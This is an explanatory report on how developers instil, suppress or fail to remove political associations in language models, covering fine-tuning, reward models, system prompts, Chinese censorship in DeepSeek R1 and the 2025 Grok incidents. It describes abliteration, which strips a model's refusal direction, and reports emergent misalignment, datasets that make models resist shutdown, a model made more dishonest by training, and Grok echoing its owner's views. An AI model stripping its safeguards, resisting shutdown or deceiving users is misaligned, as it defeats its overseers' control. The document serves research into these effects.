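Filtering out state media can remove a large share of the training data in languages that already have little text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which presents a collection of 118 million state media articles, reports that state media makes up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur.

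Filtering out every sentence that pairs "Harbour" with "corrupt" might still leave the association in place, because a model can also learn it through other words, as Karkada and colleagues found with the months of the year.

### Fine-tuning on chosen examples

In fine-tuning, the developer collects prompts, writes or selects the desired answers, and trains the model to make those answers more likely. Like pretraining, this changes the model's internal numbers, but its aim is much more specific.

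Developers can train a model to give a specific sentence as its answer. In *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, Ko (2026), a member of Taiwan's parliament who also teaches at National Taiwan University, asked Nemotron 3.5 Bolt in Chinese whether it supported Taiwanese independence. The model, made by the American chip company Nvidia, mostly replied, "I am a language model trained by NVIDIA researchers". Ko infers that this sentence comes from Nvidia's post-training, since it is unlikely to come from ordinary web pages.

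Fine-tuning can also stop a model from giving answers it used to give. DeepSeek-R1-70B is a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 that the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned for reasoning. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) compared the two and found that Llama answered questions about subjects such as Taiwan, Tibet and human rights in China, while DeepSeek's version refused. The facts were presumably still in the model, because fine-tuning for reasoning doesn't require erasing them. Rager and colleagues note that their method can't distinguish refusals that were trained deliberately from refusals that spread by accident.

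### Ratings and reward models

Developers can't write a model answer for every question, so they also train on judgements. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score r:

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Further training makes the chatbot more likely to produce answers with high scores. This can turn a mild preference among raters into a strong tendency in the chatbot. Suppose 60% of raters prefer an answer calling a Harbour minister corrupt to one calling him careless. The first answer's score is then higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

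Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, with a strength written β. If training reaches its mathematical optimum, it multiplies the odds of A over B by

exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

With β = 0.1, this factor is (0.6/0.4)^10, or about 58. A chatbot that originally gave each answer equally often would now call the minister corrupt about 98% of the time, although 40% of raters preferred the other answer. A stronger penalty would reduce the effect. With β = 1, the chatbot would call the minister corrupt 60% of the time, matching the raters.

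A reward model can lean politically because its raters do, even if the developer never mentions politics. It can also lean because developers usually build it from a pretrained language model, which already has associations of its own. For example, if raters reward a confident tone, the reward model might give higher scores to responses that favor the party whose supporters write that way.

Evidence on how much this contributes to the political lean of real chatbots is mixed. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies that trace left-libertarian tendencies to pretraining text and reinforcement learning (training with rewards), not to explicit political intent. It adds that the contributions are hard to separate. In Rozado's comparison, chatbots leaned further left than models without post-training, which fits this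 account. In the name-swapping audit by Elbouanani and colleagues, post-training weakened the associations, which fits it less well.

Neither comparison isolates the reward model, because post-training also includes chosen examples. A more direct test would have the reward model score pairs of answers that differ only in the party they favour. If it consistently scored one party's version higher, the lean would be in the reward model itself.

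### System prompts, personas and filters

A system prompt is the cheapest tool. It can change an answer within seconds, as xAI found when an alteration steered Grok towards one political topic. Ko measured how far a prompt can move a model's stance, using pairs of opposing statements, most of them about the status of Taiwan. One statement in each pair matched the constitutional position of the Republic of China, Taiwan's official name, and the other matched the position of the People's Republic of China. The score for a pair was

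d = P(yes to the Republic of China's statement) − P(yes to the People's Republic's statement)

Ko tested a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next that hobbyists had altered to stop refusals. Without a system prompt, the model agreed, in English and in both Chinese scripts, that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic. A four-sentence system prompt raised its average score to between 0.93 and 0.97, on a scale from −1 for a model that always sides with Beijing to 1 for a model that always sides with Taipei's constitution.

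Assigning a persona has less predictable effects. Bernardelle and colleagues had seven open models answer the 62 statements of the Political Compass as 200,000 invented personas, described by details such as job, background and interests. The personas' answers covered 14% to 35% of the compass in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers set by training), and up to 49% in the largest models.

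The researchers then added an explicit political label to the personas. A right-wing authoritarian label moved every model in the intended direction. A left-wing libertarian label moved three of the four small models to the right on economics, though it worked as intended on the models with at least 70 billion parameters. Before relying on an instruction, a developer using a small model would need to check which way it moves the model.

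A developer can also place a filter outside the model to block or replace an answer before the user sees it. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) stresses the difference between such filters and behaviour learned in training. If a company publishes the model's weights (its internal numbers), outsiders can tell the two apart by running the model without the filter. They can't do this with a closed model.

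Prompts and filters leave the old association in the model, so it may reappear through the developer interface, as the recommendations did in Convovo's election test.

### Removing a direction

To remove an association, a developer has to change how the model represents words. An influential early attempt used word embeddings trained on Google News. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) showed that the embeddings completed the analogy in its title. The paper's main method, which has three steps, aims to remove such stereotypes while keeping the link between "queen" and "woman".

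1. They took ten pairs such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father", subtracted one embedding from the other, and found the direction that best accounted for these differences. They called this the gender direction, g, and gave it a length of 1.
2. They took every word that is not gendered by definition, such as "nurse", and subtracted the part of its embedding that lay along g. They then rescaled the result to length 1.
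3. They adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that both were equally close to every neutral word, such as "babysit".

The second step is a projection. For a word with embedding w, the formula is

w_new = (w − (w · g) g) / ‖w − (w · g) g‖

The product w · g measures how far the word lies along the gender direction, and the double bars stand for length. After all three steps, "nurse" is mathematically guaranteed to be equally close to both words in each adjusted pair, so a test that compares those distances must give a score of zero.

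Words can lose their link to "she" and still stay close to each other. In an invented example, three numbers represent each word, and the first is gender. "Nurse" is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and "receptionist" is (0.6, 0.64, 0.48), so their cosine similarity is 0.87. The projection sets the first number to zero and rescales the rest, giving (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0.8, 0.6). Their similarity falls only to 0.80.

Bolukbasi and colleagues called such links indirect bias. In the original embeddings, "receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football", and they attributed 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball" to gender. They also warned that many similar links are legitimate. For example, "mathematician" and "geometry" both lean male, but there are good reasons other than gender for them to be close.

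In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested how much of the grouping had survived. They took the 500 words that had leaned most strongly male and the 500 most strongly female, and used a program to sort them into two clusters without using gender labels. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 words to predict a word's original lean, then tested it on 4,000 others. Random guessing would be right about half the time in both tests.

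| | Before the projection | After the projection |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match the original lean | 99.9% | 92.5% |
| Correct predictions for new words | 98.25% | 88.88% |
| Correlation between a job's original lean and its number of male-leaning neighbours | 0.747 | 0.606 |

A second method did little better. It trained embeddings from scratch and was meant to confine gender to one number, which users could then drop. The clusters still matched the original gender lean of 85.6% of the words, and the classifier predicted it correctly for 96.53%. WEAT-style tests still showed significant links between men's names and words for careers, mathematics and science.

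The projection stopped the association from appearing in one test but did not remove it from the embeddings. Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction is a way to measure the association but does not determine it. Some of the remaining structure is probably the legitimate kind that Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted to keep. But a program that screens job applications could still use that structure to favour men, even without being given the words "he" and "she".

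Researchers now perform almost the same operation inside large language models. They record the model's internal numbers while it reads two sets of prompts, average the numbers for each set, and treat the difference between the averages as a direction. Comparing harmful requests with harmless ones gives a direction for refusal. Removing that direction from the weights, which hobbyists call abliteration, adds no new information to the model but produces "uncensored" versions that rarely refuse.

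Researchers can also add a direction, which is called steering. Ko built one for political stance from statements that used the name "Republic of China (Taiwan)". Adding it raised scores on new statements by only 0.04 to 0.06 on the scale from −1 to 1, and subtracting it lowered them by more. Using that full name in the questions, and naming the People's Republic in full, raised scores by 0.10 to 0.33. A direction can therefore correspond to a political viewpoint and still give a developer little control over it, at least in the models Ko tested. Ko ran all of them in heavily compressed form, so the figures may differ for the full versions.

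### Tiananmen Square as a hard case

Chinese rules require public AI services to "adhere to the core socialist values", which gives developers in China a reason to weaken some associations with the Tiananmen Square crackdown and strengthen others. In June 1989, the army crushed protests centred on the square, in Beijing. The official death toll usually cited is 241, including soldiers, while other estimates range from several hundred to several thousand. The authorities called the protests a "turmoil" and then a "counter-revolutionary riot", and later used a milder phrase about political turmoil in the spring and summer of 1989.

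DeepSeek released the weights of R1, its reasoning model, in January 2025. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, collected about 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored but that three American models did not flag as unsafe. The censorship persisted when people ran R1 on their own computers, so a filter on DeepSeek's website can't explain it.

The censorship took two forms. R1 refused to discuss the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, but when asked about the background to Taiwan's independence movement, it produced a speech about national reunification. Across the collection, 97.3% of the censored answers were approving statements of this second kind and only 2.7% were refusals, so an auditor who counted only refusals would have missed nearly all of the censorship.

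A model can contain facts that it does not state. *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* (2026) compares the probabilities that an 8-billion-parameter model gives to true and false statements. The model gave a much higher probability to the true statement that the Chinese government deployed military forces against civilian protesters in 1989 than to a false alternative. But it gave a false statement a higher probability than the true statement that China censors discussion of the massacre. The paper classes the first true statement as neutral and the second as provocative. But the two are about different facts, so the results may differ as much because of the subject as because of the tone.

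In February 2025, the American company Perplexity released a retrained version of R1, named R1 1776 after the year of the Declaration of Independence. Perplexity's experts listed about 300 topics that the Chinese Communist Party censors, according to Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship*. The company then gathered 40,000 user prompts that had triggered censored answers and trained the model on factual replies. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from DeepSeek R1* adds that Perplexity did not disclose its exact sources for those replies, which supplied the model's new associations.

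Perplexity tested its model *R1 1776* on more than 1,000 examples in several languages, using human annotators and AI judges to look for evasive or sanitised answers. The company describes the model's answers as "unbiased, accurate, and factual" and reports that its mathematics and reasoning scores matched the original model's.

Outside tests soon found exceptions. China Media Project's *Rehabilitating DeepSeek* (4 March 2025) reported more nuanced answers in English on most contentious topics but largely unchanged answers in Chinese. In Chinese, Perplexity's free version still called Taiwan "an inalienable part of China since ancient times" and praised the government's record in Xinjiang.

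Rager and colleagues found one possible reason. They tested two versions of a smaller R1 1776 model with 70 billion parameters, one storing each internal number in 16 bits and the other in 8 to save memory. The 16-bit version explained the Tiananmen protests and the crackdown, but the 8-bit version refused to. The 8-bit version also refused nine other groups of topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, while the 16-bit version refused none of the ten.

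A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's live service for developers had been running the compressed version, although the company had evaluated the uncompressed one. Perplexity fixed this by 8 April 2025. China Media Project tested the model before then, so it may have used the compressed version too. Compression may not explain all of the project's findings, because a model can stop refusing to answer and still repeat official claims.

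Rounding could explain how compression undoes training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fine-tuning changes an internal number from 0.500 to 0.503 and the compressed format can store only steps of 0.01. Both values round to 0.50, so the change is lost. Ko cites a measured case with a different edit, where only 52% of the intended removal took effect in some parts of an altered Nvidia model because compressed storage rounded away the rest.

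Direct edits to the model's internals have also had mixed results. Ko compared Qwen3.8-Flash-Next before and after hobbyists removed its refusal direction. The edit ended every refusal on 1989 and raised the model's scores by 0.21 to 0.34. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) observes that Chinese models refuse political questions much as they refuse harmful requests, which may be why removing one kind of refusal removed the other. The altered Qwen could discuss Tiananmen, but it still used the government's official names for the events of 1989 in its own voice.

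Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, aimed at political censorship itself. He computed a direction from 24 politically sensitive prompts and 24 matched controls, then subtracted it while four models answered:

h_new = h − α (h · v) v

Here h is the model's internal state at one layer, v is the direction and α is the strength of the edit. After Frank removed the direction, three of the four models gave accurate answers. The fourth made things up in 72% of its answers, often describing the wrong historical event. Frank thinks this model's factual knowledge was entangled with that direction.

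Setting α to 1 removes the part of h along v exactly, but this edit went further. In the one model where Frank tried several strengths, most refusals persisted at α = 2 and disappeared at α = 8. At 8, the part along v is reversed and seven times its original size, so the edit pushes the model strongly away from censorship at that layer. At 20, the model's answers became less coherent.

Frank's results also differ from Ko's because the two edits targeted different things. Frank found that the political direction and the direction for refusing harmful requests were almost at right angles in models from three companies, but nearly coincided in a fourth company's models. How much removing one direction affects the other may therefore depend on who trained the model.

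Frank also found that refusals can disappear while censorship remains. Across three generations of one model family, the refusal rate fell from 25% to 0%, while a score for promoting the party's narrative rose to its maximum. An AI judge assigned those scores, and Frank warns that AI judges reported evasion two to three times as often as people did. The fall in refusals is therefore more certain than the size of the rise in propaganda. Still, the shift from refusals to propaganda matches *R1dacted*, where approving statements greatly outnumbered refusals.

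### Associations that other people supply

A developer who does nothing about political subjects still passes on associations the model learned from other people's text. When Ko asked Nvidia's Bolt whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.91 in Simplified characters, the script of mainland China. The same sentence got 0.06 in Traditional characters, the script of Taiwan, and 0.03 in English. Statements about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea showed no such gap, so the script changed the answer only where mainland China and Taiwan differ politically.

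Ko then examined 740,000 Chinese web documents and found that Simplified text about Taiwan used Beijing's terms 3.7 times as often as Traditional text. This suggests that the model uses the script as a clue to who is writing. Removing the model's refusal direction changed its scores by at most 0.06, which is consistent with most of the difference coming from the text rather than from refusal training. Nvidia had tested the model for unwanted bias only in English.

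The same pattern appears in commercial chatbots. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 political questions in Chinese and English, translated the answers into one language and had nine people compare them without knowing the original language of each. The raters found the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China's government in 75.3% of pairs. For questions that were not about China, they chose the answer to the Chinese-language question about half the time. In a further audit of 37 countries, older GPT and Claude models tended to favour a government more in its country's language if that country had less press freedom.

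Waight and colleagues think most of this influence has so far been unintentional, because governments wrote the material to persuade people, but they warn that governments now have a reason to write for models too. They acknowledge that the audits show only correlations. The pretraining experiment makes the causal explanation more plausible but can't establish it for a commercial model whose training text is secret.

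A model can also acquire associations from another company's model. China Media Project tested Bespoke-Stratos-32B, which a Californian company had trained using R1. In its output, a recommendation to respect differing perspectives on Taiwan was immediately followed by the claim that the island is an integral part of Chinese territory. Nvidia also lists text generated by Chinese models among Bolt's post-training data, although Ko can't tell whether that text contributed to the model's answers.

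Chatbots can pick up content from some sites through live search, without any training on it. Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects that mainstream news outlets barely cover. A search on such a subject may return only pages written by a government or its allies. Each model gave 128 answers on contested subjects, and about 70% of them repeated disputed or false claims from sites aligned with the Kremlin.

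This rate applies to subjects chosen for their lack of other coverage, so it doesn't describe answers about Russia in general. The problem is also easier to fix than one in the training text. The organisation suggests a regularly updated list of sites for models to exclude, which a developer could apply without retraining the model, though it would not change what the model had already learned.

### Which abilities the evidence supports

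| Tool | Make an association appear | Stop it from appearing | Remove it from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Yes, in experiments on small models | Plausible, but copies and indirect links get past filters | Not shown |
| Fine-tuning | Yes | Yes, though sometimes not in every language or after compression | Not shown |
| Ratings and rewards | Likely, since they reinforce what raters prefer | Likely, for the same reason | Not shown |
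| System prompts and personas | Yes, often strongly, but small models can move the wrong way | Yes, while the instruction is in place | No |
| Direct edits to internals | Weakly for political stance | Yes for refusals, less so for a political position | Only in part |

The evidence that developers can control associations is strongest for making them appear, reasonably good for stopping them from appearing, and weakest for removing them, partly because removal is harder to test. Although one reappearance shows that an association is still there, no number of clean answers can prove that it has gone. A developer who claims to have removed one should at least try to recover it from neighbouring words, as Gonen and Goldberg did, and test the model in other languages, without its system prompt, and in the compressed form that customers will use.

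A developer could probably bring the Harbour Party's 71 down to about 50 with a few sentences in the system prompt. Fine-tuning might keep it there when a customer leaves those sentences out. Neither change would show that the model had lost the association, which could still affect how it summarises a story about a Harbour minister who has resigned.

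## Whether developers know what else their training changes

In an invented case, a developer fine-tunes a chatbot on 200 careful answers about party finances. Afterwards, the chatbot assigns "corrupt" to the Harbour Party in 50 of 100 runs, down from 71. The same training may also have had side effects, which are changes on subjects it did not address, such as how the chatbot writes about prisons, farm subsidies or vaccines. Unless the developer looks for side effects, she won't know what else she has changed in the model's politics.

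### Training on economics, testing on crime

In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) had a Claude model give a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer to each of 200 economics questions. The right-leaning answers supported free markets and expressed distrust of state intervention, but in dry academic prose that named no parties or politicians. All the data passed OpenAI's moderation check for fine-tuning. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, on each set of answers.

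To look for side effects, they asked each copy about subjects outside economics. An AI judge scored every answer from 0 (strongly right-leaning) to 1 (strongly left-leaning). The shift on a prompt p is

Δ(p) = average score of the fine-tuned model on p − average score of the original model on p

A negative shift is a move to the right. The researchers define the breadth of the effect as the range of subjects with a significant average shift.

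| Subject | Right-leaning data | Left-leaning data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | −0.32 | +0.20 | −0.11 |
| Environment and nature | −0.25 | +0.17 | −0.10 |
| Health and medicine | −0.17 | +0.23 | −0.05 |
| Cultural taste | −0.13 | +0.20 | −0.02 |
| Hobbies and games (control) | −0.02 | +0.05 | 0.00 |

Both the right-leaning and the left-leaning data shifted answers on all ten ideological subjects in the test, by an average of 0.20 in the expected direction. Answers to questions such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing hardly changed.

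Data that a company might actually use had similar effects. Fine-tuning on 50 answers for a human resources department, which tended to attribute individual complaints to systems and structures, shifted the model 90% as far left as the left-leaning economics data did. Fine-tuning on 100 answers about music that preferred country to pop and hip-hop changed the model's results on a German questionnaire that matches voters with parties. The original model's answers were closest to the Greens' positions, but after this training they were closest to those of the AfD, the party furthest to the right in the German parliament.

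Some of the changes were in word associations. The researchers asked the models to choose between physical directions, such as turning left or right at a fork. The original model chose options such as "right", "clockwise" and "starboard" 47% of the time. The share rose to 54% after training on right-leaning economics and fell to 42% after training on left-leaning economics.

None of this showed up in a standard test of ability. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the original model scored 94.6%, the right-leaning copy 94.1% and the left-leaning copy 94.5%. A developer who checked only such scores would conclude that the training had done no harm.

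Graham and colleagues also measured how far the original model's answers shifted when its prompt included five question-and-answer pairs from the training data. They subtracted this shift from the one produced by fine-tuning and called the difference amplification. On new economics questions, the examples in the prompt produced most of the shift that fine-tuning did. On crime, fine-tuning on right-leaning data gave a shift of −0.31 in this comparison, while right-leaning examples in the prompt gave +0.11, a move to the left. The amplification was −0.42. With left-leaning data, fine-tuning and prompting moved the answers on crime about equally, by 0.18 and 0.19.

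The researchers conclude that putting examples in a prompt is an easy way to predict the direction in which fine-tuning will move a model. Their figures support this better for the left-leaning data than for the right-leaning data. With the right-leaning data, the average shift over the ten subjects was only −0.01 from prompting, compared with −0.21 from fine-tuning, so a developer who relied on prompting would have expected almost no side effects. Prompting also used 5 examples while fine-tuning used 200, so some of fine-tuning's larger effect may come from the amount of data.

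The experiment gave weaker results on Gemma 3 12B, a Google model with downloadable weights. The left-leaning economics data shifted it by +0.087 and the right-leaning economics data by −0.039. The balanced data shifted it by −0.060, further to the right than the right-leaning data did.

### Which shifts belong to the test

The Gemma result raises the possibility that some shifts come from fine-tuning on any data, or from how the test works on a fine-tuned model. A smaller study shows how hard these explanations are to tell apart. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-32B, an Alibaba model, on about 100 examples each. Every example was a question about the model's favourite sports team, with a name as the answer. One copy learned to prefer teams from coastal American states, and the other learned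 to prefer teams from the South.

Terry expected the coastal copy to become more liberal and the Southern one more conservative. The models answered nine preregistered questions by rating, from 0 to 9, how much they supported gay marriage, abortion, each of the two main parties and so on. The original model put more than 95% of its probability on a single number for eight of the nine questions. Both fine-tuned copies spread their answers more widely and sometimes gave very different ones. For gay marriage, they sometimes answered 1 where the original almost always answered 9. For the immigration enforcement agency ICE, they often answered 0 where the original answered 5.

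But the two copies had changed in much the same way. Both expressed more support for gun rights and abortion than the original did, so neither had become clearly liberal or conservative. When Terry asked the models to explain their most unusual ratings, some answers justified the rating and others contradicted it. For example, after rating gay marriage at 1, the Southern copy sometimes wrote, "My response should have been a 9".

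Terry could not explain the changes but offers several possibilities. The original model usually denies having opinions, so the training may have taught it to express them. The copies may also have become less coherent and produced noise, or something about sports may have mattered. A third copy, trained to name a favourite colour, would have helped separate these explanations. If it had changed in the same way, the choice of teams would have been irrelevant.

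Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) included this kind of control in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*. They fine-tuned four small open models on eight datasets, two for each of four tasks such as summarising and answering questions. In each pair, one dataset was heavily political and the other was neutral. They then gave the fine-tuned models the Political Compass questionnaire with ten different wordings of the instructions.

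Across four models, four tasks and the two axes of the compass, the neutral data significantly shifted scores in 26 of 32 cases and the political data did so in 24. Kamal and colleagues point out that people don't change their political answers after reading mathematical formulas. Models do on this test, so Kamal and colleagues doubt that it measures political views. Their count shows how often scores moved but not how far or in which direction, so the political data could still have had a distinctive effect.

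Graham and colleagues also gave their models the Political Compass test, and the results give Kamal and colleagues some support. On the economic axis, which runs from −10 (left) to 10 (right), the original GPT-4.1 scored −8.38, the copy trained on right-leaning economics scored −4.00, and the copy trained on balanced economics scored −3.50. Judged by this test alone, training on right-leaning content moved the model no further right than training on balanced content.

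The comparison between the left-leaning and right-leaning copies is much harder to dismiss. Both learned from answers to the same 200 questions in the same style, so a general effect of fine-tuning would have moved them the same way. Instead, they moved in opposite directions and ended up 0.52 apart on criminal justice, more than half the scale. Three other models used as judges gave almost the same pattern of shifts, with correlations of 0.98 to 0.99.

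The results also agreed in a test without a judge, in which the models chose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer in each of 159 pairs. The original model chose the left-leaning answer 70% of the time, the left-leaning copy 86% and the right-leaning copy 42%. These figures average over both orders of the answers. The researchers had at first always listed the right-leaning answer first, which exaggerated the shift to the right because training on right-leaning data had also made the model more likely to pick the first answer.

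How far each copy moved from the original is less certain. The balanced data produced about a third of the rightward shift on crime. Graham and colleagues suggest that even balanced economics leans right compared with GPT-4.1's usual answers. That may be so, but in their Gemma results, a copy trained on accurate food safety advice also shifted right on political subjects, by 0.032, compared with 0.039 for the copy trained on right-leaning economics. Perhaps any sober factual text moves Gemma a little to the right on this scale. To measure a political side effect, a developer therefore needs to compare the trained model with a copy trained on unrelated text as well as with the original.

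### What the examples imply about their author

The leading explanation for such side effects comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on narrowly harmful examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave harmfully on unrelated subjects. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes an account called the persona selection model. In this account, a language model learns to imitate many kinds of characters during pretraining, because many kinds of people wrote the training text. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. Insecure code is more typical of a malicious or subversive character than of a competent assistant, so training on it moves the model towards such characters, who also give bad advice about other things.

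Harmless training examples can also have side effects. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which training on outdated bird names made a model answer as if it lived in the 19th century, when most people who used those names were alive. Similarly, training a model on 200 answers in favour of free markets might make it favour longer prison sentences, because people who write such answers are more likely than average to want them, and the pretraining text contains plenty of evidence of which opinions go together.

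Bayes' rule shows how weak clues can add up. If each example is k times as likely to come from one kind of author as from another, then after n independent examples

odds after = odds before × k^n

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 5% chance that a set of answers comes from a free-market campaigner and a 95% chance that it comes from a neutral textbook author. If each answer is 1.05 times as likely to come from the campaigner as from the textbook author, the campaigner's chance rises to only 6% after 5 answers, but to 99.9% after 200. This may be one reason why five examples in a prompt had so little effect outside economics. The calculation is only an illustration, because fine-tuning does not literally carry it out and real examples overlap.

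Researchers have found evidence for this mechanism in models' internal activity. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies a "toxic persona" feature, a pattern of activity whose strength affects how much a model misbehaves. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) made well-behaved models misbehave in up to 62% of answers by strengthening single features of this kind. They also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

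These experiments dealt with harmful behaviour, and nobody has yet shown that a conservative or progressive persona works the same way. Graham and colleagues do not settle on a cause for their results. Their classical music data loosely fits the persona explanation. The answers sounded like a snobbish professor, and the resulting model leaned right on transgender people but left on the environment, a plausible mixture for one person.

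*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) also notes that the account does not predict how coherent the new persona will be, or whether the persona explains everything the model does. *Persona-Model Collapse* proposes that harmful training can also damage a model's ability to keep characters distinct and consistent. Such damage would fit Terry's confused sports fans better than a switch to a new political identity would, although Terry did not test this.

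### Predicting side effects and measuring them

If researchers understood the mechanism well, they could read a dataset and predict its side effects. Ye and colleagues tested whether machine learning researchers can do this. The team built thousands of small datasets that look like ordinary training data but change a model's behaviour in one of eight unrelated ways, such as making it resist being shut down. None of the eight involves real politics. The team then showed the researchers samples and asked them which of the eight behaviours each dataset would cause.

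The 21 researchers whose answers counted were right 63% of the time. Random guessing would have been right 50% of the time, because many datasets caused several of the behaviours. Someone who always answered that the dataset made models resist shutdown would have beaten the researchers, because 67% of the datasets did. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, was right 86% of the time. A stricter score counts only the behaviour each dataset was built to cause. On that score, the researchers got 21% and GPT-5.6 Sol got 57%, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

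Ye and colleagues had searched for datasets that would be hard to predict, so ordinary data may be easier. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives less reason for optimism about AI forecasters. It tested whether they could predict if a given dataset would noticeably increase a given fault, such as deception or flattery, in a given model. On cases in which half of the faults appeared, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0%. A purpose-built system was right 69.7% of the time. It combined an AI's reading of the data with the model's earlier behaviour and how often each fault had appeared in other training runs.

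Forecasts can also predict the direction of a change correctly but misjudge its size. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) presents a method that predicts hidden changes in behaviour before training. In one test on Qwen2.5-32B, the method predicted that a behaviour would appear in 23.2% of answers, but after training it appeared in 63.4%.

Even without a forecast, a developer can find out what a finished model does by asking it the same questions before and after training and comparing the answers, as Graham and colleagues did. This takes little computing for small models. Fine-tuning the researchers' 16 versions of Gemma took about 1.3 hours on a single high-end chip, not counting the time to generate and score answers.

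Developers detect only the side effects they think to measure. According to Ye and colleagues, Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 partly on data about business skills, and after release this training turned out to have made the model more dishonest. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 leaps forward* reports that the company left that part of the training out of the next version. Anthropic presumably cared about honesty and tested for it, so even a developer that looks for side effects can miss one until after release.

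### Grok in 2025

The best-documented political case is Grok, from Elon Musk's company, then called xAI, though it mostly concerns system prompts rather than fine-tuning. Musk had complained for months that Grok was too "woke" and repeated the views of established media. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) and The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* record most of the changes in this table.

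| Date in 2025 | Change | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| February | An instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation | xAI blamed an employee and removed it |
| May | An "unauthorized modification" to the prompt about a political topic | Grok raised "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball and taxes |
| 4–6 July | Instructions to treat media opinions as biased and not to avoid well-substantiated "politically incorrect" claims | Grok's answers on several subjects moved to the right |
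| 7 July | A code update that brought back old instructions | Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic comments on 8 July |
| 11 July | An instruction not to trust mainstream media blindly | The move to the right continued |
| 15 July | The return of an earlier prompt that allowed "politically incorrect" answers | xAI also told Grok not to rely on Musk's stated beliefs |

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review.

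On 8 July, after a troll account with a Jewish surname had insulted children who died in a flood, Grok repeated an antisemitic meme about such surnames. It named Hitler when another user asked which historical figure would be best suited to deal with the problem, and it also called itself "MechaHitler". xAI took the chatbot offline that evening. Musk wrote the next day that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

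xAI's later explanation was more specific. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the company said that the code update of 7 July had brought back outdated instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours. Willison (2025), a software developer who follows such changes on a blog, quotes the three instructions that xAI blamed. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and be engaging. xAI identified them by experimenting with the prompt after the event. It concluded that they had led Grok to match hateful posts in order to engage the user.

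Outsiders could not fully check this account. Willison found that the line about offending people did not appear in xAI's published prompt history. Czopek and Snoswell, in *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?*, both point to the published instructions about politically incorrect claims as a likely factor. The two explanations are compatible, since Grok may have received both sets of instructions on 8 July.

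A different problem appeared with Grok 4, which xAI released on 9 July. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, asked it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. The model searched X for Musk's posts about it before answering "Israel", although the system prompt contained no instruction to do this. When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, the model gave a long comparison of both sides. Tests by the news agency AFP, carried by SpaceDaily, found that Grok consulted Musk's views on only some questions.

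Willison guessed that this was an accident, and that the model looked up Musk's view when asked for its own because it could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner. xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July. It added an instruction that answers must not stem from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that xAI also promised to fix the underlying model, which suggests that the company did not expect the instruction to be enough.

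### Forty-one questions, several prompts

The New York Times measured how far the changes to the prompt had moved Grok's politics. According to The Decoder, reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, using system prompts that xAI had used at different times. If the underlying model stayed the same, this comes close to an experiment on the effect of the prompts alone.

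Some answers changed as Musk wanted. With the prompt from May, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the prompt from 6 July, it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. Musk had also objected when Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and said he would "fix that by morning". According to WUSF (2025), the new answer was low fertility rates, a subject Musk often comments on.

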